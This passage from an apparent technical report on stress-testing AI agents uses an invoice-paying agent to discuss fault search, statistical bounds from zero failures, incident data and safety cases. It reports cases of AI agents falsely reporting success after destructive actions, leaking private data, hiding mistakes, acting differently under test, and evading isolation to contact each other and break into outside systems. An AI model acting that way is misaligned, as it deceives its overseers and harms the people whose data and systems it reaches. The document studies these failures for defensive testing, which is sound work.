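- **Restore only:** the runtime forgets the payment but finds it on the list of completed payments. The bank pays once.
- **Lost reply, then restore:** the payment never made it onto the list, and the restore deletes the note. The runtime finds no trace of the payment and sends it again.

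### Searching for combinations that fail

The framework by Paduraru and colleagues replaces a fixed list of combinations with a search. The tester writes rules that a program can check against a record of the run, such as "a verification step must come shortly before any payment". The search then looks for the cheapest schedule of disturbances that breaks at least one rule. The cost of a disturbance is:

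cost = a × (tokens changed in the text) + b × (faults forced) + c × (size of the change to a reply)

The tester chooses the weights a, b and c and sets a limit on the weighted total. The limit keeps the disturbances plausible, because almost any agent will fail if every service breaks at once.

For the invoice agent, the tester could give a lost reply a weight of 1 and a restore a weight of 2, with a total limit of 4. The framework's own disturbances affect prompts, outside services, retrieved documents and memory, so the tester would have to add restores. The search finds that neither a lost reply nor a restore breaks a rule alone, but together, with a total weight of 3, they lead to a second payment. The search then returns this schedule, the broken rule and the step where it broke.

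The search can try schedules at random, build on the most promising ones, or train an attacker that chooses each disturbance after seeing which rules the previous steps broke. Any of these methods can miss a failure, so the value of a search that finds nothing depends on its fault list, cost limit and number of attempts. Paduraru and colleagues present the design without experimental results, and it isn't clear how many runs a typical search would need. The rules are also applied to a record that the tested system helps to produce, so the tester would have to add the bank's ledger to detect a payment that bypasses this record.

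When the search finds a failure, the framework saves the random seed, the tools' replies or stand-ins for the tools, the retrieved documents and the schedule of faults so that a developer can repeat the failure. The developer can then repair the runtime and replay the same case after every later change.

A replay can pass without testing the repair, because the schedule assigns each fault to a numbered step and the repair can change which event happens at that step. If the bank's reply came at step 7 in the original run but comes at step 9 after the repair, a fault at step 7 may hit a harmless invoice search instead. It is safer to attach the fault to an event, such as the bank's first reply, and to confirm that the fault occurred.

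The trained attacker also loses points for schedules whose results vary between replays. This penalty makes the failures it finds easier to debug, but steers the search away from failures that a live model produces only some of the time. An invoice agent that pays twice in one run out of five would cost the company money, so the tester should repeat unstable schedules and record how often they fail.

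## What zero failures say about the failure rate

Suppose the invoice agent makes all 50 payments correctly in a test that meets the five conditions for a valid pass. An agent that gets one payment in 50 wrong on average would still have a 36% chance of the same score, so the result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. It does make high failure rates implausible.

### The highest rate that fits a perfect score

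If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut for more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations.

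| Runs without failure | Upper bound | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25.0% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 119 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

To support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the company needs about 47,000 runs in total.

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower. It also takes more evidence to tell two low rates apart than to rule out a high one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 harmless responses are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harm at the 5% level, but that multiplying the odds in favour of an acceptable rate by ten takes 458. (The second figure fits a comparison between rates of 1% and 0.5%.)

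*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up several bounds exaggerates the risk. Suppose every payment goes through four steps, and a tester runs each step 50 times without failure. The four bounds of 5.8% add up to 23%. But if the steps fail independently, the bound for the whole payment is still 5.8%, because if all four failure rates were near their bounds, at least one of the 200 runs would almost certainly have failed.

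### Runs that represent real use

The formula applies only if the tester draws the runs at random from the conditions in which the company will use the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise require test cases that are statistically representative of operational use. A tester can come close to this by picking fifty invoices at random from last year's files, but not by writing fifty invoices. Even the random sample may not represent next year's invoices, because the suppliers may differ.

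The bounds of 8.7% for the 33 scripted tasks in Zhang's suite and 2.5% for its 119 effects only illustrate the arithmetic, because the tasks aren't a random sample and the effects all took place within those tasks.

Published zeros can be hard to interpret even when they come from tests of live models. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can be used in the formula as the number of independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator may not be an exact zero, since 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

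The bound also depends on what share of failures the oracle catches. If it catches only 60% of wrong payments, 30,000 runs without a reported failure support a bound of 1 in 6,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that a perfect oracle would give. No number of runs can bound the rate of a kind of failure that the oracle can't detect.

### Thousands of trials from a few cases

Repeating a case provides less information than adding a new one. Suppose 10% of invoices have a discount for early payment, and a runtime always mishandles those but handles all others correctly. A tester draws 24 invoices at random and runs each 100 times. The chance that none of the 24 has a discount is 0.9^24, or 8%, and in that case all 2,400 runs succeed. Running each invoice another thousand times wouldn't change that 8%. If the tester instead ran 2,400 different invoices once each, the chance of missing the fault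 would be practically zero.

Xu's thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, and several of the main comparisons cover only 12. Zero failures in 12 independent cases would give an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. In another part of the study, the full runtime never wrongly blocked an operation in 1,000 trials without faults. If those trials were independent cases, the bound would be 0.3%, but they reuse six cases, for which the bound would be 39%.

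Xu also shows how much the comparison between runtimes depends on what is counted. In the follow-up experiment on lost and delayed replies, the full runtime repeated fewer effects than the simplest baseline. If every trial is counted separately, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 8 × 10^−20. If trials are grouped into the 12 cases, the full runtime did better in eight and tied in four, and the probability rises to about 0.8%, or 10% after a correction for 13 comparisons. Xu offers the second calculation only as an illustration, because even the 12 cases may not be independent.

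Repeated runs are still useful when a live model behaves differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and three responses raised the agreement to 95%. Repeating a prompt makes its result more reliable but doesn't show how the model would respond to prompts outside the test.

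### Sixty thousand synthetic cases

A program can generate any number of new cases, so a test need not repeat the same ones, but the cases may still not represent those an agent meets in real use. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) describe a system that checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. They tested the system on 60,000 synthetic cases, in 30 sets of 2,000. They generated each set from a different random seed, a number that determines the generator's random choices. The system never allowed an action that it should have denied or referred. Its average accuracy was 98.9% (95% interval 98.8% to 99.0%).

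Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compute this interval from the 30 per-seed averages rather than treating the 60,000 cases as independent draws from real use. If each set of 2,000 cases likewise counts as one observation, zero false permissions in 30 sets give an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance that a new set contains at least one. This bound holds even if cases within a set tend to fail together.

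But all 30 sets come from one generator, and its oracle applies the same rules that the system enforces. The interval covers only the variation between sets that this generator produces, so it doesn't account for ambiguous requests, undocumented office practices, a mistaken rule or a stolen signing key.

In a second test in the same paper, performance fell far outside such an interval. Two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. The system matched their decisions in 80% of the cases. In the other 30, both people would have allowed the action, but the system referred it to a person. The system again made no false permissions, but these were possible only in the 70 cases that the two people had denied or referred. Zero failures in 70 random cases would give an upper bound of 4.2% on the failure rate, but these cases weren't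 random.

### Small rates over many runs

An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure (0.99^100). *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same formula for aircraft control software, which may process ten inputs a second. The table shows the chance of no failures.

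| Failure rate per payment | 100 payments | 1,000 payments | 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A company that makes 10,000 payments a year would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong payment even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 test runs without failure to support. To have a 95% chance of a year without a wrong payment, it needs a rate below about 1 in 195,000, and supporting that rate takes about 584,000 test runs without failure.

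These figures assume independent runs. If all the failures come from one supplier's invoices, a company that doesn't use that supplier will have none.

### Attackers and updates

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one fraudulent email in a million is worded so that the invoice agent pays the wrong account. A tester who samples 30,000 such emails has only a 3% chance of including one that succeeds, and will probably report a rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who finds that wording can use it in every email, and may then succeed close to 100% of the time.

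More random samples of the same emails won't solve this problem, because the attacker's choice changes the distribution. In the harness experiment, attacks from an adaptive search got past the evolved runtime far more often than fixed attacks. A test that gives one attacker a fixed number of attempts can bound that attacker's success rate, but the bound won't hold for an attacker with a better method.

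Updates can make earlier test results irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair may introduce a new fault and could make the software worse by any amount. To regain full confidence, a tester would have to see the repaired version run for a long time without failure. For the invoice agent, a new language model or a rewritten tool description may have the same effect as a bad repair.

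Suppose the company runs 1,000 random tests each quarter and changes its model after each round. After three years it has 12,000 successes, but only the latest 1,000 involve the current model. Those 1,000 support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, while all 12,000 would support 0.025%. The earlier results are still some evidence if the models are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Tests of the runtime with scripted proposals remain valid after a model change if the runtime and its adapters stay the same.

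The company may not know when the model changes. Xu notes that the study's model names are labels from the provider's interface and don't prove which internal version produced the responses.

### Limits on proving very high reliability

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10^10 hours, so observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

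Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating what a person should believe after a test. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't close this gap, because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini found that in one command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

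Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. Suppose the runtime's check and a second reviewer each miss one fraudulent invoice in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. About 3,000 tests of each without a failure would support the separate rates. But a convincing forgery may fool both, and supporting the combined rate directly would take about 3 million tests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

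An invoice agent doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, and its runtime can be tested faster. Butler and Finelli calculate that the same one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 16 days to test if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. At the speed of Xu's full runtime on Linux, 30,000 scripted operations would take about 12 minutes. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test program and the oracle then matter more than the number of runs. Littlewood and Strigini also explain that the numerical limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that their first paper is commonly misread as setting one limit for all software.

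### Evidence that testing alone can't supply

One reply to these arguments is that testers usually know something before they start. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior evidence is especially valuable when no failures have occurred, partly because different priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. After 33 runs without failure, for example, two common priors of this kind put the chance that the next run fails at 2.9% and 1.5%. A good record with similar agents could justify a lower figure.

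Prior evidence must be very strong, however, to support a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who needs a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000, must already believe it has that chance before the test begins. Combining a good development record with a long failure-free test helps, but in their view not dramatically.

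A proof can cover every input, including those an attacker chooses. In VeriWeave Govern, a matching rule that denies an action always overrides rules that allow it. This follows from how Mohsenzadegan and colleagues define the decision, so no invoice can change the priority of the rules. But the proof applies only to the definition. The program may still contain a mistake, or the company may have written the wrong rule. A deceptive invoice could also lead the agent to describe the payment incorrectly, so that the denying rule doesn't match.

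Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it, and that reliability analysis requires few interacting parts with simple effects on each other. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems and designing the surroundings so that the complex software doesn't need extreme reliability.

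For the invoice agent, the company could ask its bank to block payments beyond a total of €5,000 a month to accounts that a clerk hasn't registered in person. If the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't change it or register accounts, the company can lose at most €60,000 a year on payments to unregistered accounts. That maximum doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate, the next model update or the attacker's skill. Wrong payments to registered suppliers would still need a separate limit.

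## From a passing suite to a safety claim

Suppose the invoice runtime passes a suite that meets the conditions for a valid result, and the company's auditor asks what this proves. The company could answer with any of five claims, which the table lists roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence the company needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard works on these cases | The runtime pays once in every scripted case with a lost reply, and pays twice when the tester removes the safeguard | A case that nobody wrote |
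| The runtime does better than an alternative | Results from both runtimes on the same invoices and faults | The alternative is a poor one, or both are unsafe |
| Fewer than 1 in 500 payments go wrong under stated conditions | About 1,500 payments without a mistake, for invoices drawn at random from those conditions | The conditions change, or an attacker chooses the invoice |
| The runtime withstands attackers who adapt | Attacks on a frozen version by skilled testers who know its design, with a stated number of attempts | A better attacker, or more attempts |
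| The agent is acceptably safe in use | All of the above, limits on the damage, records from live use, and a decision about how much loss is acceptable | A gap in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim |

Xu's and Zhang's scripted experiments support claims about specific cases and comparisons between configurations, but not claims about how often payments go wrong in real use.

How much a safeguard appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested safeguards for systems that combine several AI components. Systems with at least three of the safeguards recovered from faults in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this is a naive baseline, since many companies already retry failed calls with increasing delays. The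 gain over an ordinary production system could be much smaller.

### Six premises

To get from "the suite passes" to "the agent is acceptably safe", the company needs at least six premises:

1. The stressors cover the hazards.
2. The oracle sees the harm.
3. The tested version is the one in use.
4. Test conditions resemble real use.
5. The number of trials is sufficient.
6. Attackers are no stronger than the testers.

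In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the argument connecting test results to a safety claim is the weak point for agents. A company can have a clear claim and sound test results but no good reason to expect the same behaviour in live use.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If the company is 90% sure of each one, the chance that all six are true is 53% if they are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they aren't. If any premise is false, the passing suite is no longer a good reason to call the agent safe, though the agent may still be safe.

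### Stressors and real incidents

Testers choose stressors for the hazards they know about, and live systems may fail in other ways. Paul and Nandy's collection of 150 incident reports offers a rough check. They took 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from companies whose names they withheld. They included an incident only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the root cause, and the problem had affected users or alerted on-call staff. They excluded incidents with external causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made the damage worse.

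The table below sorts the incidents by the kind of test that could have triggered a similar failure. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, but Paul and Nandy did not match incidents to tests, and some types of failure could fit in more than one row.

| Kind of test | Types of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Announced faults | Slow tools, rate limits, endless retries | 24 |
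| Faults in data or formats | Changed tool or output formats, number and text conversion errors | 31 |
| Hostile adapters | Hostile text in retrieved documents, bypassed safety rules, tools that gain extra permissions | 18 |
| Rollback | None listed | 0 |
| Privacy | None listed | 0 |
| None of these | Outdated search indexes, new kinds of questions, invented answers based on poor search results, overload, abandoned tasks | 53 |
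| Unclear | Types that the paper groups as "other" | 24 |

By this count, a suite with every kind of test in the table could trigger 73 of the 150 incidents, about half. The most common type of failure, with 16 incidents, was an outdated or mismatched search index. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a different embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. The search kept returning documents, but they were irrelevant, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

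An invoice agent with this fault might check a bill against the wrong supplier's contract. A tester could cover such cases by corrupting search results. This might also reproduce the failure seen in 12 incidents, in which a model invented content after a poor search, and would bring the total covered to 101 of 150 incidents.

But failures are easier to trigger than to notice. Paul and Nandy classify 51% of the incidents as silent, meaning the system passed all its health checks while producing wrong results. Silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

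The zero counts for rollback and privacy are weak evidence that such failures are rare. If a merchant keeps a second payment and nobody notices, or an account number is written to a log that nobody reads, the incident probably won't meet the criteria for inclusion. Some entries from issue trackers may also be developers' bug reports rather than failures in a working business, and the 53 company incidents come from only a few organisations. At least one documented root cause is doubtful. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 and then failed a test for exact equality, but the two values are the same number in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

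The percentages are also shares of reported incidents, not failure rates, because nobody counted how often the same systems worked. When OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour in September 2026, including models hiding mistakes from users, it similarly warned that the reports were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026). The invoice company can calculate a failure rate from its own records because it knows how many payments the agent has made.

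No list of stressors will be complete, and Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's test suite is adequate. But the company doesn't have to foresee every cause of a wrong payment if its bank limits the total loss. That limit doesn't help with invoices the agent never pays, so the company also needs a separate check for those, such as a weekly list of overdue bills.

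### Harm that nobody looks for

Agents can report success when they have failed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week study from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers used and tried to break agents on a live server. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source runtime, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. They had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access.

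One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email in the email provider's mailbox, and Ash could no longer read its mail.

An oracle that relied on Ash's report would have recorded a success. One that searched only Ash's own computer might have done the same, even though it was independent of the report. One that checked only whether the email still existed would have missed the damage to the email setup.

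Newer models can have this problem too. A Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how an agent can pass a privacy test that only requests sensitive data directly, yet still leak that data. An agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number, bank account and medical details included.

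People can be unreliable oracles too. The owner of two agents shut one down because they seemed stuck in an endless conversation, but a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

An oracle that checks only for known kinds of harm will miss others. A tester can avoid much of this problem by listing the expected changes and treating any other change as a failure until someone explains it. For a batch of 50 invoices, the list might contain 50 payments, 50 updated records and a few messages to suppliers. A deleted email setup would then stand out even if nobody had anticipated it. But the tester can compare actual changes with the list only in systems the company can inspect. If the agent leaks an account number, the comparison can reveal the outgoing message but not what the recipient does with the number.

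Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they occur. They also gave outsiders direct access to the agents' communication channels, against OpenClaw's security advice, and set no restrictions on tools. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a runtime with strict permissions. But the invoice agent can't fully follow OpenClaw's advice either, because it has to read emails from suppliers.

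### A tested version that keeps changing

A company may test one version of a runtime and deploy another. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes that a test result should count only for the exact software and policy tested, and only while everything the result depends on stays the same. A program would recheck this just before an important action. Koch developed the scheme for releasing software and hardware designs, but it would also suit payments. The invoice company could take a digital fingerprint of the runtime, policy, adapters and tool descriptions. If the currency converter's developer rewrote its description, the fingerprint would change, and the agent would stop paying until someone had rerun the affected tests.

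But an agent can change without an update. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps state becomes a different test object from one week to the next. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own operating instructions. After six months, the invoice agent may have notes on 400 suppliers that no test has covered, and the provider may have changed the model without changing its name.

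The company can partly address this by keeping the operating instructions where the agent can't edit them, running the suite on a copy of the agent with its real accumulated memory, and giving each result an expiry date. Richard and colleagues recommend defining expiry conditions and assigning an owner to any uncertainty that testing can't remove. When nobody knows exactly what a result depends on, Koch's scheme requires more retesting for high-risk work, rather than the assumption that nothing has changed.

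If the check is so strict that every small change to a tool description stops all payments, staff will be tempted to override it. Koch's tests show only that the reference software follows its rules in scripted scenarios, and Koch doesn't claim that the scheme has made production systems safer.

### Test conditions and live conditions

A simulated bank that moves no money and suppliers who follow a script make testing safe but less realistic. Short tests can also miss failures that emerge through ordinary use over a longer period. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had told it when to stop. The team spent several days refining the instruction. The agent could easily have passed a five-minute test with a single email.

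Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI advises developers to track this and set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Testers usually assume that the test environment is isolated, but they need to test that assumption too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. According to OpenAI's incident report, models also got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also reported that agents had already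 used the package store to communicate in May.

Without isolation, test runs may influence each other, so the tester can't count them as independent trials, and a test may have effects outside the test system. The invoice company should therefore check whether one test run can read another's files and whether a request from the test system can reach the real bank. It should check by attempting both, because a configuration file shows only what someone intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a continuous version of this check, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

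Even a well-isolated test can't reproduce everything about live use, but the company can introduce the agent in stages. At first, the agent could propose payments while a clerk makes them. It could then pay invoices of up to €100 itself, and later larger ones. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence can come only from live operation, so an organisation has to keep renewing its decision to deploy an agent.

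Early stages leave gaps, though. While the clerk makes the payments, the runtime never has to recover from a lost reply. A fraudster may also wait until the agent can pay enough to make an attack worthwhile.

### Enough trials and strong enough attackers

No realistic number of tests can rule out wrong payments, but the company may not need to rule them out. Suppose it makes 10,000 payments a year, loses an average of €1,000 on each wrong one and can accept losses of €20,000 a year. It can then tolerate 20 wrong payments a year, or 1 in 500, and about 1,500 random tests without a failure would support that rate at the 95% confidence level. Because this calculation relies on an average loss, it doesn't protect against a single €500,000 mistake, so the company would also need to limit the size of each payment.

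Attackers are harder to account for. They can make more attempts than the tester, study the runtime after its release and use models that didn't exist at the time of the test. Shapira and colleagues note that one example can show that a system is vulnerable, but showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran experiments on hijacking agents with hostile instructions. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports CAISI's conclusion that evaluations have to adapt to anticipate weaknesses that may not yet be known.

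A tester can make up for some of this by scripting proposals for fraudulent payments, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The result then doesn't depend on how persuasive a future attacker's emails are. An attacker could still find a bug in the runtime, though, and the test doesn't cover fraud within the rules. For example, if a registered supplier bills the company for paper it never delivered, the payment may pass every check.

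### Test results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the method is hard to transfer to AI because traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack.

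The same paper lists seven kinds of evidence: empirical results, explanations of how a system works internally, comparisons, expert judgement, formal methods, data from live operation, and results from models of the system. A stress-test suite mainly provides empirical results and comparisons.

For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that it can pay invoices of up to €2,000 to registered suppliers for a year, with expected losses of at most €20,000. The table shows part of a possible case, with invented details.

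| Supporting claim | Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay an unregistered account | The bank's written confirmation, and test payments that the bank rejects | The bank changes its rules or its interface |
| A lost reply doesn't cause a second payment | Fault tests, with the bank's ledger as the oracle | The runtime or the bank adapter changes |
| Fewer than 1 in 500 payments go wrong | 1,500 random invoices from last year, then records of live payments | The company changes the model or takes on new kinds of suppliers |
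| Clerks notice wrong payments within two days | Mistakes that a manager plants among the daily records | Staff leave, or the workload grows |
| The company can bear the remaining fraud by registered suppliers | Past losses and a director's decision | Every year |

The suite provides most of the evidence for the claim about lost replies, some for the failure rate, and little or none for the claims about clerks and remaining fraud. Koch's scheme defines in advance what each source of evidence can establish. A unit test, for example, can't establish that an authorized person approved a payment. The scheme also prevents good results from hiding bad ones. If one fault test leads to a second payment and 49 don't, the claim about lost replies has no valid support until someone resolves the conflict.

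A company that wants to deploy an agent can, to some extent, reasonably choose a claim that fits the evidence it already has. Richard and colleagues find that the documented testing practices can't support broad claims about whole agent systems, but that mature methods could support narrower ones. However, a narrow claim protects the company only if the runtime enforces the claim's limits. If the agent can also pay a €3,000 invoice, evidence about payments of up to €2,000 isn't enough.

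It also helps if someone other than the tester decides whether to deploy. Richard and colleagues separate this decision from testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which judges the data against criteria. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes the decision, and also considers need, cost and schedule.

AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results.) OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

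The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the deployment of models. A safety case of this kind would therefore not replace the invoice company's own, even if the agent used the same model. It would cover the model's behaviour in OpenAI's training environment, not the payments the company's runtime allows. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage from research to public release.

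### Official guidance

Guidance on testing agents is still general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices for agents than other stages of development. Its "Validated Deployment" principle calls for evaluation and release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. On this principle, an agent that pays invoices needs stricter tests than one that only drafts replies to suppliers. The company would also need criteria for updating and withdrawing the agent. The document refers to two international standards from 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in an organisation and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk.

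In the United States, CAISI asked the public in January 2026 how to assess the security of agents. A month later, it launched an initiative on standards for them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, with guidance to follow. (CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute.)

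*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, gives more specific advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The document lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Two of them apply directly to the premises about oracles and test conditions. They advise organisations to validate and secure their monitors and, after an incident, to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

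The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. If the invoice agent found the bank password and made a payment with it on its own, that could be a control incident. If a hostile adapter told the agent to use the password, the payment would not be one. An invoice company that based its tests on this definition alone would therefore leave out hostile adapters. It would still have to decide how many payments to test and how much money it can afford to lose.
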